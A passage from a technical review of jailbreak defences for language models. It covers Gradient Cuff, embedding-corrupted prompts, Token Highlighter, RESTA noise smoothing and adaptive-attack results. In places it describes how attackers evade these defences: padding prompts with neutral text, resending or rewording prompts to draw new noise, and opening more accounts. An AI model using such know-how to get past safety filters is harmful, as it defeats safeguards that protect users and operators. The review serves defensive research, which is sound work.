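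The second step accounts for much of this. Without it, the average refusal rate over the six attacks was 69.8% on Llama-2 and 29.6% on Vicuna. Adding it raised the rates to 88.3% and 74.3%, while refusals of ordinary prompts rose by only one to three percentage points. The fluent attacks were again the hardest to catch on Vicuna, where about half of the AutoDAN prompts got past the defence.

Matching replies against a list of phrases is a crude way to recognise refusals. A model that replies "I'm sorry, I don't understand" to a Base64 string counts as having refused, which may make the Base64 results look better than they are. Hu and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 judge the answers. By its judgements, Gradient Cuff cut the average attack success rate from 46% to 13% on Vicuna and from 16% to 3% on Llama-2. SmoothLLM did slightly better on Llama-2, at 2%, but Hu and colleagues attribute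 this to SmoothLLM garbling the requests so badly that the answers were harmless.

Gradient Cuff reports results for only two attacks on newer models, Base64 and GCG. The defence raised refusals of Base64 prompts from 3% to 100% on Qwen2-7B and from 1% to 66% on Gemma-7B. The GCG prompts were built against Vicuna, and both models already refused most of them without the defence.

Each check takes at most N(P + 1) = 110 answers, or 10 if the prompt fails the first step. With the answers run in parallel, the average time on Vicuna was 4.6 seconds, compared with 0.4 seconds without a defence, and memory use rose from 26 to 42 gigabytes. As with the noise search, ordinary prompts need the full check.

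The test of ordinary prompts was easy. Hu and colleagues took them from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chat models, and first removed every prompt that the site's operators had flagged as toxic. This may also have removed harmless requests that only sound harmful.

Vicuna's low threshold could be a problem for such requests. Suppose the model refuses a harmless question 10% of the time, with or without noise. With ten answers per measurement, chance variation in f would by itself push Δ above 13 percentage points about 40% of the time. Gradient Cuff would then raise the chance of refusal from 10% to nearly 50%. On Llama-2 the same question would almost always pass, because the threshold is more than three times as high. More answers per measurement would reduce the chance variation but make the check slower.

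### Corrupting prompts on forbidden subjects

An operator who knows which subjects to block can detect prompts on those subjects directly, without looking for signs of a refusal. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, train a separate classifier to recognise prompts on a forbidden subject, then corrupt the embeddings of the prompts it flags. Other prompts reach the model unchanged. The method comes from research on unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as though it had never been trained on certain data. Here the operator changes only the model's input, so the model retains what it learned from that data.

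Liu and colleagues point out that an operator with an accurate classifier could return a standard refusal. They corrupt the prompt instead because a model that had never seen the data would guess or give a wrong answer rather than refuse.

The corruption changes only the first coordinate of each token's embedding, by an amount that depends on a single strength s. Setting s requires a target for how an ignorant model would perform. On a multiple-choice test with four options the natural target is 25%, the score from guessing, so the distance from the target is

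D(s) = |accuracy at strength s − 25%|.

The procedure measures D slightly above and slightly below the current s, estimates the slope from the difference, and moves s downhill:

new s = s − η [D(s + δ) − D(s − δ)] / 2δ,

where δ is the size of the test step and η controls how far each update goes. This requires only running the model and scoring its answers. Where a task involves several measures, D is the average distance over all of them.

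Liu and colleagues set s once, using Zephyr-7B and 100 questions written by GPT-4, and then used the same value for 100 models with between 0.5 and 236 billion parameters. Noise strengths usually don't transfer between models, but one value can work here because a strength that is too high works as well as the right one. Once the corruption makes a question unreadable, accuracy stays near 25% however much further s rises. An operator who wants the model to refuse has a much narrower range of usable strengths, because too much noise makes the model produce gibberish.

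The main test used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It also used MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to check for side effects. RMU is a competing method that changes the model's weights.

| Model and method | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, original | 64.2% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 58.9% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 29.7% | 47.1% | 28.1% | 57.5% |
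| Zephyr-7B, corrupted prompts | 24.7% | 26.5% | 24.4% | 58.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat, original | 76.5% | 57.4% | 48.9% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Chat, corrupted prompts | 23.2% | 27.0% | 23.8% | 74.7% |

Scores on hazardous questions fell to about the level of guessing, and MMLU scores didn't change. Liu and colleagues got a similar result with made-up biographies they had first taught to two models. With corrupted prompts, the models' answers about the "forgotten" people were statistically almost indistinguishable from those of models that had never seen the biographies.

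All of this depends on the classifier. Each multiple-choice prompt began with a line naming its subject, which gave the first classifiers an unfair advantage. Other researchers found that these classifiers had learned to rely on that line and not on the question. Liu and colleagues then trained new classifiers without the line.

The new classifiers make more mistakes on closely related subjects. When the team tried to block law but keep jurisprudence, the classifier wrongly flagged 8 of 108 jurisprudence questions. Corrupting those eight should lower accuracy by about 3.6 points on average, but the reported score is 74.1% both before and after, so it probably comes from the earlier classifier. RMU did far worse on this test, at 37.0%, so blocking a subject with a classifier still looks much more precise than retraining.

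How often a classifier wrongly flags questions on unrelated subjects depends on its decision threshold. With thresholds that Liu and colleagues tuned on separate data, the law classifier flagged 8.7% of questions from a collection of general tests, and the physics classifier flagged 7.2%. Without tuning, both flagged about 0.1%. The error rates of the classifier for hazardous subjects stayed at about 1% or below with or without tuning, except in a deliberately hard test where it had seen few examples and missed about 27% of the hazardous questions.

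If the classifier flags a harmless question, the user gets no warning. The model answers a garbled version of the question, perhaps fluently but wrongly, and someone asking about a medicine could act on the answer. After a refusal, they would at least know to look elsewhere. The lack of warning does help the operator, because it gives an attacker less feedback about what set off the defence.

Disguised prompts got past the classifier more often than plain ones. For the made-up biographies, the original classifier missed 7.5% of prompts with jailbreak-style text at the beginning or end. Training on such examples cut this to 1.75%, and a similar classifier for hazardous subjects missed 3.5%. The classifier reads only a limited stretch of a prompt, so an attacker could also try to evade it by adding neutral text. Liu and colleagues suggest checking overlapping stretches and flagging the prompt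 if any of them looks forbidden.

### Shrinking embeddings and searching for safer ones

Hu and colleagues also developed Token Highlighter, which shrinks the embeddings of the tokens that do most to make the model agree. It takes a target reply y, such as "Sure, I'd like to help you with this", and scores each token by

Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x)‖,

as *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* gives it. P(y | x) is the probability of that reply to the prompt x, and ∇ is its gradient with respect to the embedding xᵢ of the i-th token.

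In its comparison of defences, *Attention Slipping* set Token Highlighter to shrink the embeddings of the top-scoring 25% of tokens in every prompt, which means five embeddings in an ordinary 20-token question. Unlike the detectors, Token Highlighter therefore also alters ordinary prompts, but it needs only one gradient computation and one answer instead of dozens of model calls. *Computational Safety for Generative AI* reports that it reduced jailbreaks while balancing this against the quality of ordinary answers. Many harmless requests also make the model likely to begin with "Sure", and the score doesn't distinguish them from harmful ones.

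Two methods from 2026 adjust the embeddings until an outside scorer rates the answer acceptable. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) reduced the toxicity of 20-token continuations from models with no safety training. They extended the approach to chat models in *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026). There, OpenAI's moderation service scores the answer from 0 to 1 in 13 categories of harm, and the method adjusts the embeddings to lower the highest score.

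It estimates a gradient much as Gradient Cuff does, but uses the harm score in place of f and a separate random vector for each token. Each step moves the embeddings a fixed distance in the direction that lowers the score, and pulls them back if they have turned too far from the original prompt. The process stops when the score drops below 0.1 or after ten steps. Most prompts needed two steps or fewer.

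The tests covered five models, from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, with 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts and 400 plain harmful requests. Saglam and Kalogerias report in their abstract that the method neutralised every answer the moderation service had flagged, though elsewhere in the paper they say it neutralised nearly all of them. In every case the nearest tokens to the final embeddings were still those of the original prompt. The changes could still have been large, because embeddings have so many dimensions that even a noise vector longer than the embedding itself usually leaves the nearest token the same.

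The harm results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the same service guides the search and grades the outcome. The search continues until an answer passes the service's check, so the final answer will pass whether or not it is safe. Grading the answers with a second judge would be a fairer test. The service also checked only the first 128 tokens, so it would miss anything harmful after that.

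An operator who can score every answer could simply withhold any that scores above 0.1. This needs one score per answer, whereas each optimisation step needs a new answer and a new score for every random vector. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the user gets something more useful than a refusal. Saglam and Kalogerias's method doesn't force the model to refuse, so the model might give general safety information instead, but a harm score doesn't measure how helpful an answer is.

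As a control, the paper includes a kind of harmless prompt that the other tests lack: 210 prompts that are framed like jailbreaks but ask for nothing harmful. Harm scores didn't rise for any model. This doesn't confirm that the method avoids blanket refusals, as the paper claims, because a refusal also gets a low harm score. A better reason to expect few new refusals is that no search is needed when the first answer already scores below 0.1, so the user can have that answer. Counting refusals on the same 210 prompts would show whether the method causes new ones, and would be just as useful for Gradient Cuff and the noise search.

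### The model's own refusals or a separate judge

These methods depend on different sources of judgement about what is harmful, and they put different amounts of extra work on an ordinary request.

| Method | What it relies on | Extra work for an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Noise search | The model's refusals | 50 to 300 short replies |
| Gradient Cuff | The model's refusals | 110 answers |
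| Corrupted prompts | A classifier trained on the forbidden subject | One run of a small classifier |
| Token Highlighter | The model's tendency to agree | One gradient computation |
| Optimised embeddings | An outside harm score | One score, if the first answer passes |

A method that looks for refusals works only on a model that refuses. On a model like Mistral 7B Instruct, which often answers undisguised harmful requests, the noise search would often find no refusals and Gradient Cuff would often measure no change. The same would be true of an abliterated model that an operator had downloaded by mistake. A separate classifier or harm score would work as well on these models as on any other.

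Relying on the model's refusals has advantages too. The operator doesn't have to list forbidden subjects in advance or train anything, and the check follows whatever policy the developer trained into the model. A classifier recognises only the subjects in its training data. Liu and colleagues' classifier for hazardous knowledge, for example, would let a request for help with blackmail through with no tokens corrupted.

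The two approaches may also fail on different prompts. On Qwen2.5, Llama Guard 3 caught 18% of AutoDAN-Turbo prompts and the noise search caught 52%. If their misses were independent, using both would catch about 61% on Qwen2.5 and about 82% on Vicuna. The true figures could be lower, because a prompt persuasive enough to get past one may well get past the other. Lin and colleagues have both sets of verdicts on the same prompts, so they could check this by counting how many got past both.

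## What noise costs on ordinary requests

The detectors described above leave most ordinary answers unchanged, but RESTA alters how every answer begins, so its side effects reach every user. Hase and colleagues measured these effects with AlpacaEval and IFEval, which assess different aspects of an answer.

An AlpacaEval score is the rate at which a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to reference answers, corrected for judges' tendency to favour long answers. A score of 50% means that the judge had no overall preference. Hase and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and stored answers from Vicuna-13B as the reference. Vicuna without a defence scored 61.5%, perhaps because an earlier version of it generated the stored answers.

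IFEval measures whether a model follows exact instructions, such as a required number of words. A prompt counts as a success only if the answer follows every checkable instruction in it.

Suppose a user asks for three bullet points in lower case and gets four good ones. A judge may still prefer that answer to the reference answer, but IFEval counts it as a failure. Small losses also compound when a prompt contains several instructions. If noise lowers the chance of following each of two independent instructions from 90% to 80%, the chance of following both falls from 81% to 64%.

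### The cost on Vicuna

The table gives Vicuna-13B's scores with hard directional noise. Each loss is a percentage of the undefended score.

| σ | AlpacaEval | Loss | IFEval | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.5% | | 47.0% | |
| 0.4 | 60.5% | 2% | 44.4% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 57.7% | 6% | 31.4% | 33% |
| 1.0 | 50.3% | 18% | 27.5% | 41% |

The standard errors are roughly 1.7 percentage points on AlpacaEval (805 prompts) and 2.1 on IFEval (541 prompts), so the losses at σ = 0.4 could be chance. The IFEval loss at σ = 0.8 is far too big to be chance, as the model stopped following a third of the prompts it had followed without noise. AlpacaEval shows only a small loss at this setting, so it is not enough on its own to measure the effect of noise on ordinary requests.

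This is surprising at first, because after 20 tokens the model receives the clean prompt again, including any instruction the noise obscured.

SmoothLLM, which generates the whole answer from a garbled prompt, cut Vicuna's AlpacaEval score by 55% and its IFEval score by 49%. RESTA goes back to the clean prompt partway through the answer, and at σ = 1.0 it cut the IFEval score by 41% but the AlpacaEval score by only 18%. Going back to the clean prompt therefore seems to preserve the general quality of an answer much better than its adherence to exact instructions.

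The rest of the explanation is conjecture, but there are several plausible reasons:

- A model can break some instructions in its first few words. If a user wants only JSON and the answer opens with "Here is", nothing the model writes later can fix it. RESTA relies on models continuing as they began, and that habit works against the user here.
- An exact instruction may depend on one or two tokens, such as "three" or "not", whereas many words in a prompt usually point to its subject.
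- The vote can make a misreading more certain. If each noisy copy has a 40% chance of opening in the required format, that format wins at least six of ten votes only 17% of the time.
- By the earlier estimate, hard directional noise reverses about one embedding in 290 at σ = 0.4 and one in 11 at σ = 0.8, and two-thirds of the total IFEval loss occurs between those two settings.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) tentatively supports the second reason. It reports signs that Gaussian noise on token embeddings gives a model's layers inputs unlike those they normally receive. The noise seems to affect, among other parts, attention heads that copy names from the prompt into the answer. A model that copies badly would have trouble following instructions to use a particular word.

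IFEval's results could test the first reason. If it is right, RESTA should make instructions about an answer's format or opening fail much more often, with a smaller effect on instructions about its total length or ending. The checking program already scores each instruction separately, so the test would not require generating new answers.

### Other models and other kinds of noise

Lin and colleagues ran the same two tests on three models. Their RESTA scores for Vicuna match the scores given above for σ = 1.0. "Noise search" is their own detector.

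| Model and test | No defence | SmoothLLM | RESTA | Noise search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, AlpacaEval | 61.5% | 27.8% | 50.3% | 61.2% |
| Vicuna-13B, IFEval | 47.0% | 24.0% | 27.5% | 47.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, AlpacaEval | 53.2% | 14.1% | 48.9% | 52.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, IFEval | 38.3% | 18.7% | 36.8% | 37.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 68.7% | 17.2% | 59.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 61.6% | 31.3% | 57.0% | 61.6% |

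On Qwen2.5, RESTA lowered the AlpacaEval score by 13% and the IFEval score by 7%, so following exact instructions, which IFEval measures, didn't decline the most on every model. Lin and colleagues don't give the noise scale for Qwen2.5, so we can't place its losses on the Vicuna curve.

On Llama-2, Hase and colleagues got the same scores with RESTA as Lin and colleagues, but only 51% on AlpacaEval without a defence. By their figures, the noise lowered the score on each test by about 4%, while Lin and colleagues' figures give a loss of 8% on AlpacaEval. Either loss is small, even though the orthogonal noise they used, with σ = 0.05, moves each token's embedding by about three times its length. This may be because orthogonal noise can't reverse an embedding, or Llama-2 may be less sensitive to noise than Vicuna.

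The advantages of hard noise against PAIR and soft noise against RS, mentioned earlier, are higher AlpacaEval scores at equal attack success rates. With soft noise at σ = 1.5, the setting used against RS, Vicuna scored 59.2% on AlpacaEval and 34.8% on IFEval. Both scores are slightly better than with hard noise at 0.8, but the two settings were tested against different attacks, so the scores don't show that soft noise is better overall.

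RESTA defended against GCG much better than the character vote did, and Vicuna handled ordinary requests at least as well with it. Vicuna scored 31.4% on IFEval with either the character vote or hard noise at 0.8, but its AlpacaEval score was ten points lower with the character vote.

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that character noise disturbed the token sequence four to ten times as much as deleting whole words did at the same rate of corruption. This may be part of why character noise harms performance so much.

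### Choosing σ

An operator should set σ using a strict task such as IFEval as well as a preference score such as AlpacaEval. Suppose a company will accept a 10% loss on ordinary requests. On Vicuna, hard noise at σ = 0.8 stays within that limit on AlpacaEval but exceeds it on IFEval. Of the three published settings, only σ = 0.4 meets the limit on both, and half of the PAIR prompts still succeed at that setting. On Qwen2.5, RESTA is within the limit on IFEval but not on AlpacaEval.

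The strict task should resemble what the customers do. A service that extracts dates from invoices should count correct dates, because neither public test is a good measure of that.

### Long prompts, code, mathematics and other languages

Both groups of researchers measured how much RESTA degrades performance on ordinary requests using only AlpacaEval and IFEval, which consist mostly of short English prompts. Evidence about other tasks comes from studies that had different aims and usually added noise somewhere other than the input embeddings.

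RESTA's design suggests that short exact answers are most at risk. RESTA switches back to the clean prompt at token 21, but a date, a multiple-choice letter or a single line of code may be finished before then. Longer programs continue past that point, but they often open with a function's name and arguments, and an error there can break the rest of the code.

Models that reason before they answer should lose less, since they would do most of their reasoning from the clean prompt.

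A tokenizer tends to split words into more pieces in languages that are rare in its training data, and each piece gets its own noise. The errors might average out, or one damaged piece might spoil the whole word. An operator who serves such languages would have to measure the effect.

The closest measurements of how noise on the input embeddings affects ordinary requests are in *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026). It proposes a blockchain whose participants earn rewards by running language models, and it adds noise to the prompt embeddings to stop them from reusing old computations. In its tests on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the noise raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by at most 1.3% and lowered accuracy on three multiple-choice tests by at most 0.67 points.

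Those results are weak evidence about how a defence would affect ordinary requests. The strongest noise moved a token's embedding by about 40% of the typical length of GPT-2's embeddings, whereas the weakest isotropic noise that Hase and colleagues found to have any effect on GCG moved one by about two-thirds. On HellaSwag, one of the three tests, GPT-2 scored 25% without noise, which is the score expected from guessing among four options, so noise couldn't lower it much. Each test also used only 100 examples.

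Privacy researchers have studied stronger noise. In *Input Reconstruction Attack against Vertical Federated Large Language Models*, Zheng (2023) considered a user who runs a model's lower layers locally, adds Gaussian noise to the resulting hidden states to hide the text, and sends them to a provider. ChatGLM-6B answered questions about passages, with inputs of about 220 tokens. Its accuracy had fallen sharply by σ = 5 and reached zero at σ = 15.

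Tripling the noise took the model from a clear loss of accuracy to total failure. The exact values don't carry over to input embeddings, but accuracy could fall as sharply there. Noise can also make a prompt unusable to the model while leaving much of its content recoverable. Even when accuracy was near zero, Zheng could still reconstruct around half of the input tokens from the noisy hidden states at layer 20.

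Weak noise in a model's upper layers seems to do almost no harm. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025) reports that a model with no training on noise had 70.1% accuracy on a set of common-sense questions without noise and 70.8% with it. Noise does more harm in mathematics, and Shahani and Scheutz saw a maths model lose most of its correct answers under stronger noise throughout its layers.

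### Fine-tuning with noisy embeddings

An operator with open weights can also train the model to cope with noise. The best-known method that adds noise to embeddings during training has a different purpose. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, wanted better answers from models fine-tuned on small sets of instructions. For a training sequence of L tokens with d-dimensional embeddings, they replaced the embeddings e with

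e + (α / √(Ld)) u,

where each coordinate of u is a random number between −1 and 1, and α sets the strength. Such a number has an average square of 1/3, so the noise moves the whole sequence by about α/√3 and each token by about α/√(3L).

The NEFTune paper used a noise scale α between 5 and 15. In a 100-token sequence, that moves each token's embedding by 0.29 to 0.87. The isotropic noise that disrupts GCG prompts on Vicuna moves each embedding by 0.7 to 2.9, so most NEFTune training uses much weaker noise than a defence would need.

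Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction dataset, scored 29.8% on AlpacaEval without the noise and 64.7% with it. Scores on standard multiple-choice tests hardly changed. The noise also nearly tripled the average length of an answer, and AlpacaEval did not correct for length at the time.

Longer answers explain only part of the gain. When Jain and colleagues told a model trained without noise to write long and comprehensive answers, its score rose from 32% to 48%, while the version trained with noise reached 62%. They suggest noise stops a model from memorising the exact wording and format of its training examples, but say they don't fully understand why it works.

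Later results are more mixed, and the gains show up mainly in preference scores:

- *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) reports that NEFTune helped on AlpacaEval 2.0, a harder version of the test, but didn't consistently raise scores on MT-Bench, another test of chat models.
- *TACOS* (2025) reports a rise from 8.1% to 9.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Llama-2-7B.
- *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) combined NEFTune with another training method. The thesis *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) puts the largest extra gain on AlpacaEval at 13.3 points, but calls the benefits context-dependent.
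- *End-to-End Breast Cancer Radiotherapy Planning via LMMs with Consistency Embedding* (2023) reports that too much noise in training noticeably lowered a medical model's performance on data from outside its training source.

These results come from NEFTune models answering clean prompts, so they don't show that the models tolerate noise added at inference. A noise defence also needs the model to keep refusing harmful requests, which Jain and colleagues didn't test rigorously.

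### Training on the noise used at inference

The direct approach is to train with the same noise that the model will meet in use. For a prompt with embeddings e and a good answer y, the operator would adjust the weights to reduce the average of

−log P(y | e + z)

over many draws of the noise z. To match RESTA, z would have the same kind and scale as in use, and would fall only on the user's tokens.

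Tao and colleagues took a similar approach with text, where training on noise of a chosen scale improved accuracy under noise by up to 19% without lowering performance on clean text. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes training with noise and then voting over noisy inputs, as RESTA does. Its models classify network traffic, and the method appears to add noise to measurements of that traffic instead of to embeddings.

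Matched training could also weaken the defence. A model trained to interpret ordinary requests through noise may also interpret PAIR's prompts through it, since both are fluent text. The training helps only if it improves ordinary answers more than it helps attacks. An operator would have to measure the attack success rate again, and might need more noise to bring it back to the old level. Including harmful requests with refusals in the training data might help, and some defences that change the text train refusals on noisy prompts.

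Hase et al. and Lin et al. both ran RESTA on standard chat models, so their results don't show how it would work after NEFTune or matched training.

### Removing the noise before the model reads it

A denoiser estimates the original embeddings from the noisy ones. For plain text, it would undo the defence, even though it sounds like a way to protect ordinary users.

The row of the embedding table closest to a noised embedding is nearly always still the original token's, so a denoiser could recover nearly every token of an ordinary request. It could do the same for a jailbreak prompt, and the model would then receive the attack almost unchanged.

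A useful denoiser would have to restore the request without restoring the attack. Self-denoised smoothing attempts this for text, and its mixed results in tests by Pratap and colleagues suggest that it is hard.

Denoising makes more sense for a service that accepts embeddings directly. The service could move each submitted vector part of the way towards the nearest real token's embedding. This would change the vector less than replacing it with that embedding, but it would still distort customers' soft prompts.

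## How far the reported results can be trusted

Hase and colleagues tested RESTA with jailbreak prompts that other people had built against undefended models. The tests therefore show how well existing prompts work against RESTA, not what an attacker who knew about the defence could achieve. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), who published the prompts in *JailbreakBench*, call replaying them possibly the simplest type of evaluation and warn that it gives only a lower bound on the success rate of the worst-case attack.

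### Rerunning attacks against the defended model

RESTA remained nearly as effective when Lin and colleagues reran PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo against models it defended. Both attacks can use the model's replies to revise a prompt that the defence has blocked. Lin and colleagues ran the same test on their own noise search and several other defences. The table compares these adaptive results with the earlier ones.

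| Model and attack | RESTA, earlier | RESTA, adaptive | Noise search, earlier | Noise search, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B, PAIR | 30% | 36% | 0% | 2% |
| Vicuna-13B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 44% | 48% | 26% | 33% |
| Llama-2-7B, PAIR | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 20% | 25% | 10% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR | 22% | 24% | 4% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AutoDAN-Turbo | 49% | 46% | 29% | 30% |

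The average rise is just under three percentage points for each defence. Lin and colleagues don't say how many prompts each rate is based on. If each is based on 100, RESTA's average rise has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the true rise could be zero or as much as seven points.

The same procedure was more effective against Erase-and-Check, a defence that looks for harmful requests in shortened versions of the prompt. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate against it rose from 6% to 18% and AutoDAN-Turbo's from 37% to 50%. Rerunning these attacks can therefore expose a weakness, so the noise defences' smaller losses are mildly encouraging.

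Neither attack uses the model's weights, which anyone attacking a hosted open-weight model can download. GCG does use them, but Lin and colleagues didn't rerun it against the defended models, so the defence hasn't been tested against the strongest white-box attacker.

How much this matters depends on what the service accepts as input. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that searches guided by internal values are still unreliable when the attacker must produce text. They recommend testing with methods that work on the text directly. For a text-only service, the more important missing test may be one against a more persistent attacker using such methods, or against a skilled human. The white-box attacker is a greater threat to a service that also accepts embeddings.

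### What happened to earlier defences

A decade ago, image-recognition researchers were also proposing defences, in their case against tiny changes to an image that could make a classifier mislabel it. Nasr and colleagues recount that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences that had appeared at leading conferences.

Some of those defences relied on randomness, such as resizing each image by a random amount before classifying it. Such a defence can seem more robust than it is, because an attack tuned to the undefended classifier, or to one random draw, often fails on the next draw. An attacker who designs the attack to work across the whole range of draws can do much better.

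*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a test of randomised smoothing on models that read images. The smoothing seemed to protect the models' confidence scores when the experimenters reused an attack made for another target, but it failed in every case where they aimed the attack at the smoothing itself. They didn't run the aimed attack on all four of their models, and they say they aren't making a general claim.

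Defences for language models have often failed against attacks adapted to them. Nasr and colleagues re-examined 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in the original papers. Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Two defences that add or rearrange instructions in the prompt let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% of adapted ones. The team also held a competition with over 500 participants, who found a successful attack in every scenario.

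None of the 12 defences adds noise to embeddings, so this isn't direct evidence that RESTA would fail. But RESTA was tested with the kind of evaluation that proved misleading for those defences. Its results were also weaker to begin with, since many fluent attacks on Vicuna succeeded even when replayed.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) also gives some evidence about which defences last. It describes an automated attacker that revised its attempts to extract secrets from a model over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The only one that held was a filter in ordinary program code, which checked each answer before the user saw it and allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. RESTA and the noise search both rely on the model's own refusals. A filter for harmful content would be much less reliable than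 one for secrets, because a program can recognise a known secret by matching text, but recognising a harmful answer takes judgement.

### Trying the same prompt again

RESTA always picks the winning token, so only the noise makes its output vary, and resending a prompt draws new noise. With hard noise at σ = 0.8, 9% of GCG prompts succeeded. If each prompt had a 9% chance of succeeding on every independent try, an attacker who sent a prompt 20 times would have about an 85% chance of succeeding at least once.

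The 9% figure is the share of different prompts that succeeded on a single try, so it doesn't measure how often any one prompt would succeed if resent. If nine prompts in 100 always succeed and the rest never do, resending gains nothing. If 30 prompts succeed on 30% of tries and the other 70 never do, the single-try rate is still 9%, but about 30% of the prompts would succeed at least once in 20 tries.

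Voting makes the 85% figure less likely, because most prompts then fail or succeed more consistently. Resending helps the attacker most with prompts that succeed on about half of the noisy copies. Running every prompt 20 times would show how many such prompts there are, but Hase and colleagues report only one success rate for each setting, not how it varies over repeated draws.

An operator could remove the benefit of resending a prompt by computing the random seed (the number from which a program generates its random draws) from the prompt, so that the same prompt always gets the same noise. The computation has to include a secret key. Otherwise an attacker with the weights could work out the noise in advance, test prompts on a copy of the model and submit only one that works.

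Even with a key, changing a single word of the prompt gives a new seed and so a new draw of noise. The attacker can send 20 slightly different versions of a prompt instead of 20 identical ones, and will lose little if the attack depends on the prompt's general meaning. Ignoring spacing and capital letters when computing the seed would block only the simplest variations. Using one seed for each account would prevent these redraws, but the attacker could then tune a prompt to the fixed noise or open more accounts.

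Fixed seeds also affect ordinary users, because someone whose question draws bad noise will get the same poor answer until they reword it. Fixing the seed still seems worthwhile, since it takes almost no effort and makes faults easier to reproduce, but most of the protection has to come from limiting the number of requests.

### Two papers with different baselines

Lin and colleagues list success rates against undefended Vicuna of 80% for GCG, 69% for PAIR and 89% for RS. The RESTA paper lists 94%, 84.1% and 96% for the same attacks. Yet the two papers list identical results with RESTA in place, so Lin and colleagues probably copied those from the RESTA paper.

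The lower baselines match those Chao and colleagues published, and so do Lin and colleagues' SmoothLLM results for these three attacks. Lin and colleagues' Vicuna comparison therefore seems to combine numbers from two teams that ran their tests differently.

The two baselines for PAIR, 69% and 84.1%, probably describe the same outcome. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful goals, but its PAIR collection for Vicuna contains only 82 prompts. If 69 of them succeed, the rate is 69% of the goals or 84.1% of the prompts. RESTA's 30.4% corresponds to 25 of the 82 prompts, or 25% of the goals. A consistent comparison would therefore be 84% to 30% of the prompts, or 69% to 25% of the goals. Lin and colleagues' table shows a fall from 69% to 30%, which makes RESTA look slightly worse than it was.

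This also affects the adaptive result. If Lin and colleagues reran PAIR on all 100 goals, its success rate against RESTA on Vicuna rose to 36% from 25% rather than from 30%. That would be a rise of 11 points with a standard error of between six and seven points, which is suggestive but could still be chance.

A different judging procedure may explain the gaps for GCG and RS. The number of prompts can't explain them, because both collections have 100. Both teams used Llama-3-70B as the judge, but Hase and colleagues wrote their own instructions, under which it checks whether an answer violates ethical, legal or safety guidelines. These instructions don't include the user's request, so an objectionable answer can count as a success even if it has nothing to do with what the attacker wanted.

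On Llama-2 the difference goes the other way. Chao and colleagues report that RS succeeded 90% of the time, but Hase and colleagues got 69% with the same collection of prompts. Small differences in how the two teams formatted the input might account for this, since RS tunes part of its prompt to the exact input the model receives. If rerunning the prompts in another laboratory stopped a fifth of them from working, they were already fragile, and it is less impressive that every defence in the RESTA paper reduced their success rate to 0%.

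Lin and colleagues also combine results from two RESTA settings in one row for Vicuna. They list the 44% success rate for RS under soft noise beside the lower benign scores under hard noise at σ = 1.0. An operator reading that row would expect worse answers to ordinary requests than the soft setting gave, and could not tell how well the hard setting stops RS.

### Weak and missing baselines

SmoothLLM may have looked worse than it is. It needs a judge to sort its ten answers into harmful and safe before the vote, and Chao and colleagues used the original Llama Guard, which missed 61% of harmful answers in their own comparison of judges. If four of the ten answers were harmful and six were refusals, SmoothLLM would return a refusal with a perfect judge, but Llama Guard would typically label two or three of the harmful answers safe, and SmoothLLM would return one of them nearly 30% of the time.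 Both papers use the resulting 68% success rate for RS on Vicuna as the baseline for RESTA.

The RESTA paper's main comparison also omits an obvious alternative, blocking answers that a safety classifier flags. In an appendix, Hase and colleagues gave Llama Guard 3 the original prompts and the undefended model's answers. On Vicuna, it flagged 79 of the 80 successful GCG attacks, 55 of the 69 successful PAIR attacks and all 89 successful RS attacks. Blocking those answers would have left success rates of about 1%, 17% and 0%, compared with 2%, 30% and 44% for RESTA at its best published settings.

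The guard also flagged at least half of the failed attacks in each collection, but those were harmful requests too, so blocking them would have done little damage. Nobody adapted the attacks to the guard, and it did much worse against AutoDAN-Turbo in Lin and colleagues' tests. Even so, on these prompts, the guard looks like a better first line of defence than RESTA for a model like Vicuna.

### The judge and the length of the answers

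Chao and colleagues tested six automated judges on 300 pairs of prompts and answers. Three experts labelled each pair and agreed about 95% of the time. Llama-3-70B matched the experts' majority verdict in 90.7% of cases, wrongly flagged 11.6% of the harmless examples and missed 5.5% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard 2, which Shahani and Scheutz used to judge answers under noise, wrongly flagged 13.2% of the harmless examples and missed 10.9% of the harmful ones.

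If the Llama-3 error rates applied everywhere, a model with a true success rate t would have a measured rate of

0.945t + 0.116(1 − t).

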